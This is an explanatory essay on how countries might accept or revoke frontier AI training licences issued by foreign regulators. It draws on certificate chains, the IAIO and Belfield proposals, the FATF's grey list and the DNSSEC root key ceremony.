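# Deciding which authorities may issue frontier AI licences, and removing those that issue them improperly

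## How a licence can be authentic and still illegitimate

A frontier AI licence is a signed statement by an authority that a named developer may carry out a specified training run for one of the most capable AI models. Researchers have discussed such licences since at least 2023, mostly as a requirement that one country would place on its own developers. No international licence exists. If several countries agreed to require one, people in one country would have to decide whether to accept a licence issued by an authority in another. Aviation authorities already do this with foreign pilots' licences, and browsers do it with the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Anyone deciding whether to accept a licence would have to check that it is genuine and also judge whether the authority that issued it is legitimate, which is harder.

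Suppose two countries, A and B, have joined such an agreement. A company that runs a data centre in A receives an order from a developer for a large training run, along with a licence from B's regulator, which the company has never dealt with. B's regulator is the issuer, the body that signs licences, and the company is the relying party, which must decide whether to accept them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based largely on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves types of aircraft, shows what a licence might contain. Before a developer could train a model above some large threshold of computation, the regulator would have to grant a "Training Authorization" with details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and verification of the agreed safety and security measures.

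In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the argument for requiring a licence. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is out, and that capabilities spread quickly through copying and theft. Unlike penalties, which follow a breach, a licence is required before the activity begins. They argued that a licence for release alone might come too late, because models can be stolen before release and developers test and use them internally well before then. They cited experimental aircraft and the American register of people who hold dangerous pathogens as precedents for requiring permission at the development stage. But they thought licensing suited only the highest-risk work and could have been an excessive burden for the systems of 2023. They also warned that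 a regulator short of expertise may fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. Such a regulator can still issue licences with valid signatures.

Others, such as Ball in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, reject the idea. Ball doubts that one licensing body could cover such a wide range of risks, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a general-purpose technology.

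### What the operator can check

The operator's software first checks the licence's digital signature. Digital signatures use two large numbers, called keys, which the regulator generates as a pair. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a licence, the regulator feeds the text *m* and the private key into a calculation that produces a third number, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), and sends *s* with the text. Anyone can then compute Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns "valid" only if *s* was produced with the matching private key and from exactly the same text. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, so a valid signature establishes that somebody with access to the private key signed this exact text. It does not establish who signed it, because anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

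Anyone can generate a pair of keys, though, and put B's name on it. The operator needs a reason to believe that this public key belongs to B's regulator. The usual solution is another signed document, a certificate, in which some other body states that the key is B's. If the operator does not know that body's key either, it needs a certificate for that one too, and so on up to a key that it accepts without further proof, the root key. Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, the technical standard for certificates on the internet, gives the test for a chain of *n* certificates:

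- the holder of the root key issued certificate 1;
- for every *x* from 1 to *n* − 1, the body that certificate *x* describes is the body that issued certificate *x* + 1;
- certificate *n* is the one in question;
- every certificate in the chain was in force at the relevant time.

In the example, the holder of the root key signs a certificate for B's key, and B's regulator signs the licence with B's key. The developer can attach both documents to its order. They can pass through anyone's servers, because any tampering would invalidate a signature. With the root key already installed, the operator could check the licence's signature and the chain back to the root key offline.

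Software cannot choose the root key. Cooper calls the choice "a matter of policy" and notes that the procedure is the same whatever the choice, so the software will approve a chain from a badly chosen root just as it would from a sensible one. No higher key certifies the root, so an attacker who adds his own root key to the operator's software can issue licences that pass. The whole world does not have to share one root, because the standard also allows a chain to begin with an authority in the user's own domain. Country A's regulator could sign a certificate for country B's, and an operator in A would then be relying on its own government's judgement of B.

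A chain records that somebody accepted B on the day of signing, but B may have lost its standing since. The operator therefore consults a trusted list, which is a signed, published list of the issuers that relying parties should accept and what they should accept them for. The list keeper is the body that decides who is on it. Software can check an issuer against the list, but it has to fetch a recent copy, because the licence cannot contain one. Similarly, Cooper describes lists of cancelled internet certificates that are issued hourly, daily or weekly, and concedes that news of a cancellation may take that long to reach users. Querying an online service is faster, but the user then has to trust that service. If the software can find no usable list, the procedure ends in the status "undetermined", and somebody needs a rule for what to do next.

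A data-centre operator has more time than a browser, which has to apply its rule while a person waits for a page. Training a frontier model can take several months, as Anderljung and colleagues note, so waiting a day for a fresh list adds little delay, and the operator can check the list again throughout the run.

The next question is whether B was entitled to license this particular run. The developer comes from B but the chips are in A, so the answer depends on whether the agreement ties a regulator's powers to the developer or to the hardware. If it ties them to the developer, software can do some of the checking. Cooper recounts an early scheme for secure e-mail in which an authority could certify only names that fell under its own. A company's authority could therefore vouch only for that company's people, and users' software could check the rule mechanically. A trusted list could set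 similar limits on B's powers, and software could compare the licence with them. But the software would check only the wording of the licence against the wording of the list, so it would accept a licence for a shell company with little more than a nameplate in B's capital.

The operator will find it even harder to tell whether B made the required checks. The regulator may write in the licence that it inspected the developer's security and reviewed its risk assessment, but the signature on that statement would be just as valid if no inspection had taken place. To find out, the operator would want the inspection records, the inspectors' qualifications, an outside audit of the regulator, and perhaps a comparison of its past licences with what happened afterwards. The developer could attach a signed audit report, but then the operator has to check who the auditor is and whether the auditor did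 the work.

Cooper advises users to review an authority's written policy before they rely on its certificates, but also acknowledges that users have limited sophistication and attentiveness. Few of them seem likely to read a policy. A data-centre operator has lawyers who could review it, but the operator earns its money by accepting customers. In practice the list keeper would have to investigate on everyone's behalf, and B's entry on the trusted list would be about as reliable as that investigation.

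A licence is authentic if someone signed it with the issuer's key and nobody has altered it since. It is legitimate if an accepted issuer, acting within its powers, granted it after the required checks. The operator can check authenticity by calculation, but to check legitimacy it needs a current list of accepted issuers and evidence about B.

### Five failures, and the remedy for each

Revocation means cancelling one licence or certificate, while distrust means no longer accepting an issuer, and so some or all of what it has signed. Under Cooper's standard, the authority that issued a certificate is responsible for announcing its revocation, but relying parties, or the list keeper acting for them, can distrust an issuer without its cooperation.

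A forged licence gives no reason to distrust B and leaves it nothing to revoke, because B never issued the forged document. A developer might generate its own keys, label them with the name of B's regulator and sign itself a licence, or it might take a real licence for a small run and change the figure for computation. Either the signature or the chain then fails verification, and the operator refuses the licence.

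A stolen key is much worse. An intruder copies the private key from B's server and signs a licence for a run that B has never heard of. The licence is authentic by the definition above and passes every automatic test. B cannot cancel it by serial number, because B does not know it exists. The remedy is for whoever issued the certificate for B's key to revoke that certificate, which also invalidates every legitimate licence B signed with the key. B then has to get a new key and sign the legitimate licences again. Cooper's format for revocation lists can record a reason, such as the compromise of a key, and the date when the list's issuer suspects the problem began, which may be earlier than the revocation. That date is of limited help, because a thief with the key can put any date on a licence, so B also needs an independent record of what it issued and when.

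Revocation is enough if B took reasonable care of its key and reported the theft promptly. If B was careless or hid the theft, giving it a new key solves little, and distrusting it is better. Browser makers reached that conclusion about DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that intruders broke into in 2011.

Improper issuance means issuing a licence without the required checks or outside the issuer's powers, and it can happen without a break-in. Suppose a minister wants the training run to start before an election, and an official at B's regulator signs the licence without the security inspection. If this was a single lapse, and B finds it and revokes the licence, the matter can end there. But the regulator at fault is also the one with the power to revoke. If it skipped the inspection on purpose, it has no reason to revoke the licence, and it may have issued others in the same way. Relying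 parties cannot tell from the licences themselves which were issued properly. The only remedy they control is then to distrust all of the regulator's licences, including those of developers who passed a real inspection and may be halfway through a run.

B can also do all the checks properly and still exceed its powers. Suppose the agreement lets B license developers established in B, but it licenses a company from country C that C's regulator had refused. If B misread the company's registration, revoking the licence corrects the mistake. But if B insists that it may license whomever it likes, the other countries have a dispute with B itself that revoking one licence will not end. They might then distrust B only in part, still accepting its licences for its own developers but rejecting the rest.

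Last, a body might issue licences although nobody has admitted it. Country D stays out of the agreement, sets up a licensing office and signs licences in its own name with its own key. The licences are not forged, and D's office may even be competent, but the operator refuses them because the office's key does not lead to a root key the operator accepts and its name is not on the trusted list. The office was never accepted, so there is no acceptance to withdraw. If B signs a certificate for D's office, however, D's licences then have a chain to the root. Internet certificates deal with this by marking whether the holder may issue certificates to others. The holder of the root key could likewise allow B to sign licences and nothing else. Without such a limit, someone has to revoke the certificate for D, and the other countries will want to know why B signed it.

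### What existed in late 2026

Governments had only issued declarations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in September, 22 political leaders endorsed a call for UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement is not binding and specifies no technical thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. In November, governments and companies backed a text in Paris on independent assessments and incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

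The United States had something resembling national licensing for releases, but not for training runs. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release, but informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Commentators disagree about what to call this. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* says the country has "started licensing AI releases", while Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* denies that the United States has any licensing of frontier AI, which is fair if licensing means a system based on a statute. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* calls the practice a de facto licensing regime and complains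 that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. If B's regulator worked like that, an operator in A could never show that it had made the required checks, because there would be no list of them.

TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body to test frontier models from any country, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. Hassabis does not explain how a US-based body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Under an older proposal, an International AI Organization would certify national regulators and leave them to oversee developers.

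## Proposals to certify national AI regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries, rather than companies or AI projects, for keeping to international standards of oversight. The IAIO would examine country B's laws and regulator and list the result, so that a data-centre operator in country A could look it up instead of judging B for itself. Trager and colleagues expected countries with advanced AI industries to introduce licensing, or something close to it, within a few years, and they designed the IAIO to build on those national systems.

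### What the IAIO would certify

A group of like-minded governments would found the organisation. Trager and colleagues recommended that a global summit start the process and that governments agree on the structure within six months of the summit, while a smaller group of countries considered going ahead in parallel. They saw no need for a treaty. ICANN, the non-profit company that coordinates the internet's domain names, and the OSCE, which monitors elections, were both founded without one. They were unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the United Nations, because the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over civil aviation or nuclear power. Their model for the board was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule would give the leading AI states a say in judging their own regulators,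 though Trager and colleagues also wanted seats for other countries and for technical and civil-society experts.

Before certifying a country, the IAIO would check that it had written the international standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. Under the standards sketched in the proposal, a country would have to require three licences. A developer would need the first for each model trained with more than a threshold amount of computation. The suggested threshold is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs). The developer would also have to tell its regulator in advance about the training procedure, data and hardware. A firm that trains large models would need a second licence, which would depend on its security and record of compliance. The third would cover data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 specialised chips, and would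 forbid them to supply computing power to unlicensed firms or projects.

The operator in A would therefore risk its own licence by accepting a bad one from a customer. But Trager and colleagues did not explain whether the operator could accept a project licence from B, or whether A's regulator would have to license the run again. If the IAIO certified B, A would learn that B has decent oversight. The countries would still need a rule obliging A to accept B's licences.

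The IAIO would audit countries, and each country's own regulator would inspect the firms. Trager and colleagues chose this division mainly to protect secrets. International inspectors could learn the leading developers' algorithms and take that knowledge home, so governments would probably refuse to let them in. A country without the staff for inspections could ask the IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf, but would impose any penalties itself.

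The drawback is that the IAIO would know least about the regulators that matter most. It would rely largely on what those governments told it about their own regulation, perhaps supplemented by a register of where the world's AI chips are. If B's regulator skipped an inspection, the IAIO could not tell from B's laws or from the regulator's budget and staff. Trager and colleagues suggested that the leading AI states might also assess other countries themselves, as the American aviation regulator does, but acknowledged that separate national checks could make the IAIO's certificate less valuable.

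### Giving certification force

The IAIO's members would enforce certification through their trade laws, since the IAIO itself would have no power to punish anyone. They would ban the import or sale of any product with AI from an uncertified country in its supply chain. Developers in uncertified countries would lose access to members' markets, which would give them a reason to press their own governments to qualify. Members would also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. Certification would not guarantee access to these chips, since governments restrict them for other reasons too.

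Trager and colleagues also described a stronger version, in which a country must pass these trade bans into law before the IAIO will certify it. When a country breaks an international agreement, some other government usually has to find the will to punish it, and each would rather leave that to someone else. If the bans are already law, enforcement happens by default, and avoiding it takes political effort. They conceded that if one or two large markets left, others could drop the requirement, and the agreement might not survive.

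The import ban looks much harder to apply than the export ban. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but they cannot tell by looking at a gearbox whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model, and users can reach a model over the internet without any goods crossing a border. Trager and colleagues admitted that software is harder to control than physical goods and hoped export-control law would develop to deal with this problem.

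They also argued that the bans would be compatible with world trade law, which lets countries restrict trade for safety and security. The safety exception does not cover measures that discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably. A country that shut out B for a fault it tolerated in an ally would weaken its legal defence, so countries would have a practical reason to want written grounds for any removal.

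### What the proposal leaves out

The plan covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues defined to exclude any system whose development a government directly controls for defence, intelligence or similarly sensitive work. They chose this scope because private firms do most frontier development. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with an estimated $3 billion from the federal government. They also did not want civilian rules to wait for arms control, which is slow. But the definition lets B avoid licensing a training run by putting the run under its defence ministry's authority. An operator in A might then receive an order with a letter from the ministry instead of a licence, and the plan contains no test for whether the letter is true.

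Trager and colleagues said even less about how a country would lose its certificate. They wrote that a country must achieve and maintain full compliance, and that the threat of losing access to markets would keep countries compliant. In the chapter that describes the IAIO, they set out no procedure for withdrawing a certificate. They did not specify who could open a case, what evidence they would need, how the board would vote or whether the country could appeal.

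The proposal also does not cover licences that B has already issued. When the IAIO withdraws B's certificate, a developer may be two months into a training run under one of them, and the operator needs to know whether to stop the chips that day or let the run finish. A's importers need to know whether products containing models that B licensed a year earlier have become illegal. Trager and colleagues left the details of their scheme to later work, which is reasonable for a proposal for a new institution. But the threat of losing market access only works if somebody can carry it out, and B's government would expect a long argument before anyone did.

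### Approving and monitoring individual training runs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, focused more on individual training runs. Under his plan, companies would at first only notify their government of planned frontier runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval before starting, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. His threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the figure Trager and colleagues had offered as an example and about five times his estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

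Such an approval would closely resemble the licence that the operator in A receives. Belfield would also have the largest data centres send auditors anonymised reports of how customers use their chips. The auditors could check these reports by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Runs that broke the rules would have to stop.

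Belfield proposed an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to harmonise the national systems and monitor compliance. He contrasted it with the IAIO, which would certify jurisdictions. His agency would monitor projects, meaning firms and their computing clusters, and might inspect them. He considered the difference one of degree.

Belfield's agency would be more likely than the IAIO to catch improperly issued licences. If B's regulator approved a run without checking the developer's security, an inspector in the data centre could find the security flaws, whereas the IAIO would have to infer the failure from B's paperwork. But Trager and colleagues thought governments would refuse this kind of access, and Belfield expected it to take a long time to secure. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model agreement on inspections. To protect trade secrets, Belfield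 suggested that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Those inspectors would catch a hidden run, but they would learn little about whether B's regulator had read the risk assessment.

Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. The companies that dominate the supply chain are based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of allied governments could impose the ban without waiting for other countries. If the excluded country later complied, the participants could reassess it. Belfield did not say how they would decide or how long they could take.

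The ban would also take effect slowly. Belfield pointed out that developers need each new generation of chips to stay competitive, but B's data centres would keep their existing chips and could finish any run already under way on them. Building the check into the hardware would work faster. Belfield described chips that work only while they receive signed certificates from an outside party, and chips that will not start a frontier run until several parties have approved it. These chips would do the checking in place of the operator, and whoever controlled the approvals could stop a run in B from abroad. He expected the engineering to take years, and a government might well hesitate to buy computers that a foreign authority can switch off.

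He thought his agency was more likely to consist of American allies than to include China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the existing chip controls and fears of espionage. He also expected large buyers of chips without effective regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to resent being shut out. The same few governments would set the standards, hold the chips and decide who complied, so B would have some grounds to suspect them of motives other than safety.

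### How the Financial Action Task Force demotes a country

Neither plan sets out in detail how to demote a country and let it back in. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of the models for the IAIO, has run such a process for years. The FATF is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its process starts with a peer review, called a mutual evaluation, of a country's laws and of how well its authorities apply them. Reviewers assess eleven outcomes to judge how well the laws are applied, and Trager and colleagues wanted the IAIO to do something similar. A country with serious weaknesses may end up on one of two public lists, which outsiders call the grey list and the black list.

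FATF's grey list of 19 June 2026, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), has 22 entries. Every country on it has made a high-level political commitment to correct the faults it lists by agreed dates. Kuwait, for example, still had to explain the reporting rules to its estate agents and dealers in precious metals, make its register of company owners accurate, and prosecute more cases involving cash carried across the border.

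The consequences come in grades:

| Status | What the FATF asks other countries to do |
|---|---|
| On neither list | Nothing specific to that country |
| Grey list | Take the published faults into account in their own analysis of risk, without cutting off whole classes of customers |
| Black list | Apply enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers and transactions |
| Black list, most serious cases | Apply countermeasures to protect the financial system |

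To leave the grey list, a country first reports that it has carried out its plan. If the FATF agrees that the plan is substantially complete, it sends a team to verify on site that the reforms have begun and are being sustained, and that the government still supports them. In June 2026, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco were waiting for a visit. Algeria and Namibia left the list at that month's meeting, 20 and 28 months respectively after the FATF had identified their faults. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined it.

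A body that keeps a list for AI could copy much of this. Because the faults are published, a country knows what it has to fix, and the visit makes it harder for the country to get off the list by passing a new law that nobody applies. A grey status would also let the IAIO warn operators about B without forcing them to stop every run that B has licensed.

This process would be too slow for training runs, however. The list gives the dates of both the peer review and the listing for four countries that joined in February or June 2026, and the two dates are 17 to 20 months apart. The countries used that time to start on their reforms, which is sensible for banking supervision, but a frontier training run would be over long before the listing. The IAIO would need an emergency step, such as refusing new licences from B while it investigates.

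Missed deadlines do not automatically put a country on the black list either. All of Vietnam's deadlines expired in May 2025, and a year later the FATF was still "strongly" urging it to act. South Sudan has been under monitoring since 2021, has missed every deadline and has made what the FATF calls limited progress, yet it too remains on the grey list. This patience may be right for a poor country that lacks trained investigators. But if B's regulator were issuing improper licences on purpose, the same patience could let it continue.

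The rule about visits can also keep a country on the list after it has finished its agreed plan. Syria and Yemen finished theirs in 2014, but the security situation has prevented the FATF from ever sending a team, so both were still on the list twelve years later. The FATF cannot reasonably take either government's word that the work is done. But an AI regulator could also be impossible to visit for reasons unrelated to its competence, and the IAIO would have to decide whether remote evidence could ever replace a visit.

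The FATF and the IAIO also treat unlisted countries in opposite ways. The FATF lists countries with problems, so banks deal as normal with any country that isn't listed, even though the FATF warns that it and its regional partners have not yet reviewed every jurisdiction. The IAIO would list the countries it had approved, and all others would lose access to the market. Slow reviews by the FATF therefore leave weak countries unlisted, while slow reviews by the IAIO would shut out competent regulators still waiting for their first examination.

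### Whether listing is political

A government on the FATF's grey list can say that its rivals put it there, and the list's membership gives the complaint some support. Most of the 22 entries are developing countries or countries in conflict, and none is a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The FATF also comments on domestic laws that governments regard as their own business. In June 2026, for example, it asked Venezuela to reconsider parts of its 2024 law on non-profit organisations.

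However, the FATF's list includes Monaco, Kuwait, the British Virgin Islands and Bulgaria, an EU member, so wealth and Western connections evidently do not guarantee an exemption. The FATF also gives its reasons for each country, so a government that disputes a finding can answer it point by point.

That reply only partly answers the charge, because the published faults can show that Kenya belongs on the list but not whether a stronger country with the same faults was left off. A critic would need to compare the peer reviews of listed and unlisted countries against the same standard to find out. Trager and colleagues saw this danger for the IAIO and called for decision procedures to keep members from using it for political ends, but they did not write any. The problem is worst with great powers, because other countries may be unwilling to exclude them, whatever the evidence, because of the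 harm to themselves.

Trager and colleagues reported that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's forty recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They added that money laundering itself is hard to measure, so it is difficult to say how much of it the improvement prevented. The IAIO might have the same problem if more and more countries passed the right laws but there was little evidence about whether their licences were any good.

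### Who could qualify in 2026

The IAIO can only certify regulators that exist and have powers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined what governments outside the United States and China had adopted or drafted. The study covered nineteen countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a developer of frontier models by their definition. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, bills, guidance and strategies, using AI models to help extract the provisions. They recorded each duty, who bears it and whether it is binding, and noted where a search had found nothing. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

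Five of the nine bodies that Schwab and colleagues classed as dedicated AI regulators had no enforcement powers. The term "regulator" fits these five only loosely, because they are the AI safety institutes of Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, which governments set up to study and test models. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. An institute like this could do the technical work behind a licence, but another authority would have to issue and enforce it.

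Looking more widely, they found eleven jurisdictions with some body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. The EU's AI Act gives the office powers to supervise models on the market and impose fines. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

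The AI Office is thus the closest to a qualified issuer of the bodies surveyed, but it does not issue licences. Its supervisory powers apply after a model reaches the market, while a training licence has to be issued before training begins. Schwab and colleagues also warned that they had based their categories partly on EU law, so the EU was likely to score well on them.

The survey found 136 provisions on testing AI or verifying claims about it, but only six were in binding law. Only two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU provision, but the detailed findings include the Korean one. For 90 of the 136, the instrument provides for self-assessment. Most of the provisions that name a safety test do not specify a benchmark or what result would count as a failure. If B had not defined a pass, an IAIO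 auditor could establish that B's regulator had received a test report, but not whether the developer had passed.

Some governments are considering the use of private auditors. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, already has a framework under which its data protection commissioner accredits certification bodies. This would help a small regulator that cannot hire enough specialists. It would also make the operator in A rely on one more party, since a careless auditor could lead B's regulator to issue an unsound licence in good faith. B would need powers to withdraw auditors' accreditation, and the IAIO would need to check that B used them.

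These findings describe only legal powers. Schwab and colleagues did not measure whether a body had the money or staff to use its powers, left out defence and national security, and called their study a working draft. They chose the sample to cover a range of regions and did not claim that it represents the world. Legal powers are still enough for a first test of who could issue licences, because a regulator without legal authority over developers fails it regardless of how good its staff are.

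The survey's other, more important limit is that it covers neither the United States nor China, which would be the main issuers if an agreement gave licensing powers to the developer's home country. Schwab and colleagues mention California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which defines frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and imposes duties concerning catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, but it does not require a licence for each training run. The federal government's informal restrictions on releases in 2026 are no closer to such a requirement.

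If the powers went instead to the country where the chips are, several of the twenty could become important issuers, provided they gave a regulator authority over data centres. They would then license foreign companies that could move their next training run to another country. The IAIO would have to watch for regulators that lowered their standards to attract these companies.

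## Who holds a root key: the internet's domain name system

Any body that certified national AI regulators would have to sign and publish its decisions, so somebody would have to hold the root key. The internet's domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers, has had a root key since 2010. ICANN keeps it in safes at two sites in the United States, and its staff normally use it only in front of outsiders from several countries. Until 2016 the US government had to approve changes to the top level of the directory, and the key stayed at the same sites after the government gave up that role.

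### What the root key signs

The top level of the directory is the root zone, a file that lists the servers responsible for each top-level domain, such as .com or .jp. Internet providers usually run the software, called a resolver, that looks up names for their customers. To find example.com, a resolver asks a root server about .com, then a .com server about example.com, and finally example.com's own server for the address. An attacker who can tamper with any of these replies can send the user to the wrong computer. The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add signatures to the replies, and a resolver that checks them is a relying party. It has the public half of the root key installed and follows a chain much like the one for licences:

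- The root key signs a short list of the root zone's public keys. The list includes the zone-signing key, which belongs to Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone.
- Verisign signs the entries in the root zone with the zone-signing key. The entry for .com contains a fingerprint of .com's key, meaning a short number computed from it.
- The operator of .com signs a fingerprint of example.com's key, and the owner of example.com signs the address.

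Engineers call the root key the key signing key, or KSK, because it signs only other keys. Arends (2026) calls it "the single trust anchor for the DNSSEC system" in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*. Someone who stole the private key could sign a list of keys that included his own zone-signing key. He could then use that zone-signing key to sign a false root zone that replaced .com's key, and continue down to any domain name. He would still have to get his false replies to the resolvers, by intercepting their traffic or taking over servers, but the signatures would all be valid, as they are on a licence signed with a stolen key.

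IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root zone. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows staff to use the key only to sign the list of keys or to prove that they hold it, and limits each signature's validity to 21 days. A thief could ignore both rules and use the key to forge the directory. Whoever controls the key can also bring the directory down by not producing new signatures, because once the last ones expire, resolvers that check signatures will reject every reply.

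### A key ceremony

IANA uses the key at formal ceremonies at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists about four ceremonies in a normal year. On 30 April 2026, participants in Culpeper signed Verisign's keys for the third quarter of the year (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, 2026). Participants in El Segundo signed the keys for the fourth quarter on 12 August.

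CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the process begins a month or two earlier, when Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys it wants to use in the coming quarter. The minimum attendance listed in IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* adds up to thirteen people. They include a ceremony administrator, who carries out most steps of a written script, and an internal witness, who records every departure from it. An outside auditor and a Verisign representative also attend. Three cryptographic officers, also outsiders, activate the key.

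Two staff members open two safes. One contains the hardware security modules, which store the private key and do the signing internally. The modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The other safe holds the smart cards that activate the modules, in deposit boxes that the officers have keys to. Three officers' cards go into the module one after another. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the security of a card depends on the locked box and the people watching.

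The participants then compare fingerprints of Verisign's file to make sure nobody has swapped it, and the administrator has the module sign the keys. IANA returns the result to Verisign. Before the equipment goes back into the safes, the staff seal it in numbered bags that show any attempt to open them. They record the numbers so that people at the next ceremony can check whether anyone has used the equipment in between. A ceremony usually takes three to four hours, according to APNIC.

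IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live, and members of the public can apply to attend. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) offers a recording of the August broadcast and separately posts the formal audit footage and other materials. Observers can check that the staff followed the script and that the seals were intact. They cannot see inside the module, so they have to rely on its maker and on the laboratory that certified it.

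The officers are volunteers whom IANA chooses from the internet's technical community, and they do not represent governments. Staff of ICANN, Verisign and Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which operates the key under contract from ICANN, cannot serve. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names seven officers for each site. It lists the fourteen under thirteen countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland, with only one under the United States. Seven other volunteers, including one from China and two from the United States, hold shares of a secret for recovering the key from a backup.

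### How many people can act, and how many can block

Threshold control means that any *k* of a key's *n* holders can use it together, but fewer than *k* cannot. Any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block its use by refusing, because only *k* − 1 are left. A lower *k* makes it easier to find enough people for a ceremony, but also easier for a few of them to conspire.

IANA requires three of a site's seven officers to operate a module, and five of the seven share holders to recover the key. The table also includes a four-of-seven rule for comparison.

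| Rule | Enough to act | Enough to block | Could two groups with no member in common both act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 (operating the key) | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 of 7 (comparison only) | 4 | 4 | No |
| 5 of 7 (recovering the key) | 5 | 3 | No |

The last column uses the rule that two groups of *k* members out of *n* must share at least 2*k* − *n* members, so they always share at least one when *k* is more than half of *n*. With three out of seven, two rival groups with no member in common could each activate a module and sign contradictory lists. IANA can tolerate this because its staff control the safes and would have to admit both groups. If governments held the cards at home, a rule of three out of seven would be dangerous.

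The two thresholds also work differently. A module in daily use contains the whole private key but will not sign until it has read three cards. For recovery, IANA encrypts the backups of the key and splits the secret that decrypts them into seven shares. One well-known way to split a secret so that any five shares recover it uses a polynomial curve of degree four. The secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any five points determine the curve and therefore the secret. With only four points, there is a matching curve for every possible secret, so four holders together learn nothing about it.

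Even five share holders could not sign anything on their own, because the encrypted backups are in IANA's safes. Three officers could not either. Each group would need help from the staff or would have to break in.

Officers would also find it hard to block a ceremony. If five officers in Virginia refused to attend, IANA could hold the ceremony in California, so a boycott would need five officers at each site, or ten of the fourteen. Even then it would probably fail. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes on film and sign without the officers if too few can come before the signatures expire. The procedure is meant for emergencies, but staff could open an objecting officer's box in the same way. The officers' main power is to make sure that ICANN cannot use the key without people finding out.

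ICANN recalls that during the pandemic it had to hold ceremonies with remote attendance only. In April 2020 the participants signed keys for three quarters at once instead of one, and they did so again in February 2021. The policy allows this in an emergency if IANA keeps the extra signatures locked away and releases them as they fall due. Signing in advance kept the DNS running, but it also weakens the officers' ability to block, because Verisign can go on for months without another ceremony.

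### Replacing the key without breaking the internet

A root key has to be replaced eventually, because someone may steal it or find a way to compute it. But every resolver that checks signatures has the current public key installed. If IANA began signing with a new key before those resolvers had installed the new public key, they would reject every reply, and the whole internet would seem to be down to their users.

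IANA therefore introduces the new key while the old one still works, by adding the new public key to a list signed with the old key. Some resolvers update automatically and accept the new key once they have detected it on the list for 30 days. The wait gives ICANN time to notice if a thief has used the old key to add a key of their own. Other resolvers get the new key through software updates or from their administrators. Later, IANA starts signing with the new key, and some months after that it marks the old one as revoked and removes it.

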